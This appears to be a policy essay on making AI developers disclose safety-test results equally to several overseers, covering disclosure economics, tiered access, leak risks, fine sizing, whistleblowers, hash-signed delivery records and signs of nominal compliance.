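Real tests cost money, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Mandatory disclosure helps consumers make better use of what firms know, but firms learn more if they can keep bad news to themselves. Either rule can be better for society.

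But less testing isn't always a loss. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on gathering information, and that mandatory disclosure is the better rule for sellers. A developer that runs a test ten times to get one presentable pass spends money on evidence that helps nobody else.

Shavell's result depends on the buyer and seller knowing equally little at the start. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a homeowner who already suspects there is water under the foundations. If the owner must show buyers any surveyor's report, they may choose not to hire a surveyor and hope buyers assume the house is ordinary. AI developers are in a similar position, since they usually know a good deal about a model before any formal test. Mandatory disclosure still does better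 in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, but voluntary disclosure can do better in more realistic versions, such as when investigating is more expensive for some sellers than others.

Bar-Gill and Porat also examine a compromise in which the seller does not have to disclose until after the sale. This encourages more investigation than requiring disclosure before the sale. It would work poorly for AI overseers, because the developer could get their verdicts before revealing the bad results.

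In *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, Henry (2009) found another way that a duty to disclose can reduce research. Suppose an overseer expects a careful developer to run a test 20 times. A developer that runs it ten times and reports all ten results looks as if it is hiding ten more, so it has to run all 20 to prove its honesty. If a disclosure rule let the overseer see how many runs took place, the developer could stop at ten. The extra runs burden the developer but may benefit society, so mandatory disclosure can do harm by removing them.

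In Henry's main case, the developer voluntarily discloses everything. The paper's other version, *Disclosure of research results*, adds that in some cases the developer withholds evidence, and that mandatory disclosure is then more attractive. Those cases are probably the relevant ones for overseers, given how many pesticide studies were missing from European files.

Test registries can also backfire. Herresthal considers a regulator that will leave a product on the market unless it sees bad news. Without a registry, a company can test in private and withdraw the product if it fails the company's own standard. With a registry, a strict regulator might ban a product over a weak warning, even though the company would still have been happy to sell it. If the regulator's and the company's safety standards are far apart, the company therefore stops testing early and may miss a danger that it would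 itself have considered serious. If they are close, the company tests just as much with or without a registry, and the regulator gains from seeing every result.

Most of these arguments are weaker if the developer needs evidence to get what it wants. In the example above, an overseer with a threshold of 0.7 would refuse an untested model, so the developer tests whether or not it has to disclose the results. A duty to disclose is more likely to discourage testing when a developer can release a model without approval, or after release, when the model stays on sale unless someone finds a problem.

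The model clause is also narrower than a duty to disclose everything, since it lets developers run private experiments. But it could make them less candid. A company that would have shown a worrying result to one overseer to get advice may show it to nobody, because all the other overseers would get it too.

#### Pair it with a duty to test

A developer that must run certain tests can't choose to stay ignorant of their results. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, it should clearly make them disclose what they find. In the two-overseer example, a duty to test for nine faults would also stop the developer from designing its evidence only for the lenient overseer.

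Governments can't control testing perfectly because they know too little about the products. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American consumer law requires bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps, and the gaps would grow with each new model.

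*When to Request Evidence?* (2026) suggests that the best policies for requesting tests make later requests depend on earlier results. If a regulator requests the same tests whatever the results, a firm can run extra tests and report only those with results it likes. An overseer could start with a short core list and add tests as it learns more. If a model did unexpectedly well at a hacking puzzle, for example, the overseer could require a test against a simulated company network.

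Mie and Rudén would go further and have authorities commission the pesticide studies themselves. The authorities would then know about every study, and companies would have less influence over its design. State institutes already do part of this when they run their own tests on AI models, but covering every important danger would take far more staff than most overseers have. It seems more realistic for developers to run the tests on the core list and for overseers to repeat a few of their own choice.

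### Leaks, rivals and conflicting orders

Each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each overseer has a 1% chance per year of leaking a sensitive file. The chance of at least one leak is about 2% with two overseers and 10% with ten. If one of the ten is careless and has a 10% chance, the total rises to 18%. The overseers should therefore address the weakest member's security before they consider limiting the number of recipients.

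Leaks could also make competitors move faster. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. In the model, laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from alerting rivals, so they warn others less often.

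In one of Ding's numerical examples, a public warning leads the rival to speed up 61% of the time. Adding a channel hidden from the rival reduces this to 8%, even though the channel reaches fewer defenders. The warnings then reduce accident risk more than six times as much. These figures depend on invented inputs, and real evidence is limited. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows a developer can react quickly to news of progress, but the news wasn't a safety warning.

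Parity among overseers doesn't require publication, so overseers could share warnings through a channel of this kind. Information is most likely to reach a rival through private evaluators that work for several developers, since their staff might use at one company what they learned at another. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off the premises, and including cooling-off periods in their contracts.

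#### Tiered access

Overseers can reduce the risk further by sorting material into tiers.

| Tier | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Each test's subject, model version, date, number of runs and result | Every listed overseer |
| Restricted | Prompts, full transcripts and scoring methods | Overseers with secure computers and vetted staff |
| Closed | Anything dangerous in itself, such as a working attack | Vetted readers on the developer's premises |

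In the two-overseer example, the basic tier would be enough for the lenient overseer, which needs to know which faults the developer tested for and which models passed, but doesn't need instructions for exploiting them. Real results are harder to interpret, so an overseer that has only the basic tier will sometimes need help from one that has read more.

Tiers could easily bring selective disclosure back. If the developer decides which tier each result goes in, it can label an embarrassing result "closed" and show it to one friendly reader. Overseers should define the tiers by type of material before testing starts, so that a pass and a fail on the same test always go to the same readers.

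#### A trusted intermediary

Another option is to keep the sensitive files with one trusted intermediary, which would receive everything from the developer and answer the other overseers' questions about it. To check which warnings developers hold back, Ding similarly proposes that an oversight body or outside evaluator keep confidential records of compulsory evaluations.

One well-defended store is easier to protect than ten, but it is also a more attractive target. A bigger concern is that the other overseers would all depend on one body's reading of the evidence, so a mistake by that body could start a persuasion cascade. The intermediary should therefore report results, leave the verdicts to the other overseers, and let their staff inspect a sample of the original files.

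Confidentiality laws may prevent one overseer from sharing what it receives with another. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to send a state office quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the office must let developers submit these confidentially and take reasonable precautions to limit who can read them. An overseer elsewhere can't assume that the office is free to pass them on. It is safer to have the developer send the same summary directly to every overseer.

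#### Orders from a home government

A developer can't satisfy a parity rule if its own government tells it to keep a model from foreign testers, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026. The model clause lets a government withhold its own classified material, but such an order could cover a whole model.

Because the clause makes every approval wait until all overseers have the results, a government could even block approvals everywhere by forbidding delivery to a single overseer. The overseers could add an exception:

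- The developer tells every listed overseer that an order exists, whom it affects and when it is due to end.
- The affected overseers postpone their verdicts.
- After 30 days, the others may give provisional verdicts, which they must reopen once the affected overseers have the results and can comment on them.

This wouldn't help if the order were secret. Overseers could ask developers to sign a monthly statement that they have withheld nothing, and treat a missing signature as a sign that they may have withheld something, although some governments might consider the missing signature a breach of the order. No agreement between overseers can override national law, so governments would have to promise each other that such orders will be rare and short.

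### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a developer only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If hiding a result is worth $10 million and overseers detect one breach in five, the fine has to be more than $50 million.

The required fine is smaller if a developer that is caught also loses its gain, for example because overseers quickly reopen their verdicts. The developer then keeps the $10 million only if it escapes detection.

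| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the developer keeps its gain | Fine needed if detection ends the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $90 million |
| 20% | $50 million | $40 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $10 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |

Reopening verdicts therefore saves little when overseers rarely catch anyone, but it makes a large difference when they usually do.

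The RAISE Act doesn't require parity, but its penalties are a useful comparison. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). An amendment cut these from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

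Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), or about $183 million a day and $1 million roughly every eight minutes. By the end of October, its annualized revenue was about $81 billion, or $222 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

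The gain from hiding a result is usually much smaller than a company's revenue. But suppose hiding one lets a company of this size release a model a week early, and the model raises revenue by just 1% that week. At the third-quarter rate, this is worth about $12.8 million before costs. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the fine would have to be about $64 million to offset that gain, which is more than even the original RAISE Act penalties.

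The Act could still help in one respect, because it treats a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework as a violation. If a developer wrote a parity commitment into that framework and then broke it, New York's attorney general could presumably seek a penalty. Foreign institutes and private evaluators couldn't sue, because the Act gives that right only to the attorney general.

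#### Why the largest fine may not be the best

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) studies a firm that can test its product and hide a bad result, and an agency that inspects and fines. Stricter enforcement makes firms hide less but also test less. The best policy can therefore involve a fine below the legal maximum, even though a larger fine would let the agency spend less on inspections. This is another reason to combine penalties with a duty to test.

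Inspections can also make hiding more rewarding for developers that escape detection. In the earlier example of Dye's theory, the overseer thought there was a 50% chance that the developer had run a test, and it put the chance of safety at 39% when the developer disclosed nothing. Suppose inspectors now find 80% of hidden failures. Fewer of the remaining silent developers are hiding one, so the overseer's estimate rises to 47%. An overseer with an approval threshold of 45% would then approve silent developers that it used to refuse, including the few that are still hiding a failure.

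Dye found that a greater chance of detection can lead a seller to disclose less often, but in Dahm and colleagues' model, raising the fine always reduces hiding. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether stronger enforcement increases disclosure. It does suggest that overseers shouldn't become less sceptical just because an inspection found nothing.

Regulators may also leave penalties unused. Dahm and colleagues note that American law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for failing to report clinical trial results, and quote campaigners who say the regulator rarely imposes them.

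Overseers can impose one penalty without going to court. If they discover a missing result, they can restart the ten working days the model clause gives them for reading. For the developer in the example above, a two-week delay would cost about $26 million, far more than any fine under the RAISE Act. This penalty works only if the developer has to wait for the overseers before releasing its AI model.

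### Make a breach likely to come out

An overseer that has signed a strict confidentiality agreement may be unable to tell other overseers what it received. Overseers should first agree among themselves on terms for sharing information, then put the same wording into every contract with a developer. The terms should at least let each overseer tell the others that a result exists, which model it concerns and when it arrived. Charnock and colleagues recommend contract templates to save time. A shared template also prevents a developer from negotiating a weaker clause with whichever overseer is most eager for access.

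Employees may know about a breach long before any overseer does. Dahm and colleagues point out that whistleblowers, lawsuits and journalists can partly substitute for inspections, and that the chance of detection depends partly on confidentiality agreements and legal protection for whistleblowers. If five employees know that the company has hidden a result, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 23%. If each has a 20% chance, it rises to 67%.

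An employee should be able to report a breach to any listed overseer, since the one in the developer's home country may have benefited from it. Contractors who run tests need the same protection. Staff also need to know about the parity rule, because someone who sends a file to one institute may not know that others should get it too.

Signed delivery records make it easier to prove a breach. For each file, the developer and the recipient would both sign an entry with the date, the time and the file's *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, so two overseers can check whether they received identical files by comparing codes, without revealing the contents to each other. If each overseer keeps its own copy of the record, the developer can't change an entry later without being noticed.

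### Signs of nominal compliance

A developer can follow the wording of a parity rule and still favour one overseer. Overseers should look for four patterns in particular.

- **Late delivery.** One overseer regularly gets files in the first hour of the two-day limit and another in the last. A large batch that arrives just before a holiday is also suspicious. The delivery records will show whether the same overseer always comes last. If the delay leaves it too little time, the reading period should start again.

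- **Altered versions.** Two reports have the same title but different hashes. The difference may be a harmless security redaction, or a softer summary, a missing appendix or results from another version of the model. The developer should supply a list of the changes and the reason for each, and the overseers should ask someone with both versions to confirm it.

- **Oral briefings.** An overseer asks unusually well-informed questions about something that isn't in the files, or its verdict refers to an explanation that the others never heard. Phone calls got around written disclosure at AT&T, and they could do the same here. After any meeting about test results, the developer should send every overseer a note of what its staff said, and the overseer that attended should correct it if necessary.

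- **Data without the means to interpret it.** An overseer receives thousands of transcripts but not the instructions given to the model, the scoring rules or the tools that the model could use. Another gets the same files along with a week of help from the developer's engineers. Equal files are then worth very different amounts.

The last pattern is the hardest to prove, because hashes match even when nobody can use the file. Overseers can test for it by trying to reproduce a random sample of the reported results from what they received. If 10 of 200 results can't be reproduced, a sample of 20 has about a two-thirds chance of including at least one of them. An overseer that can't reproduce a result should treat it as undelivered until the developer supplies what is missing.
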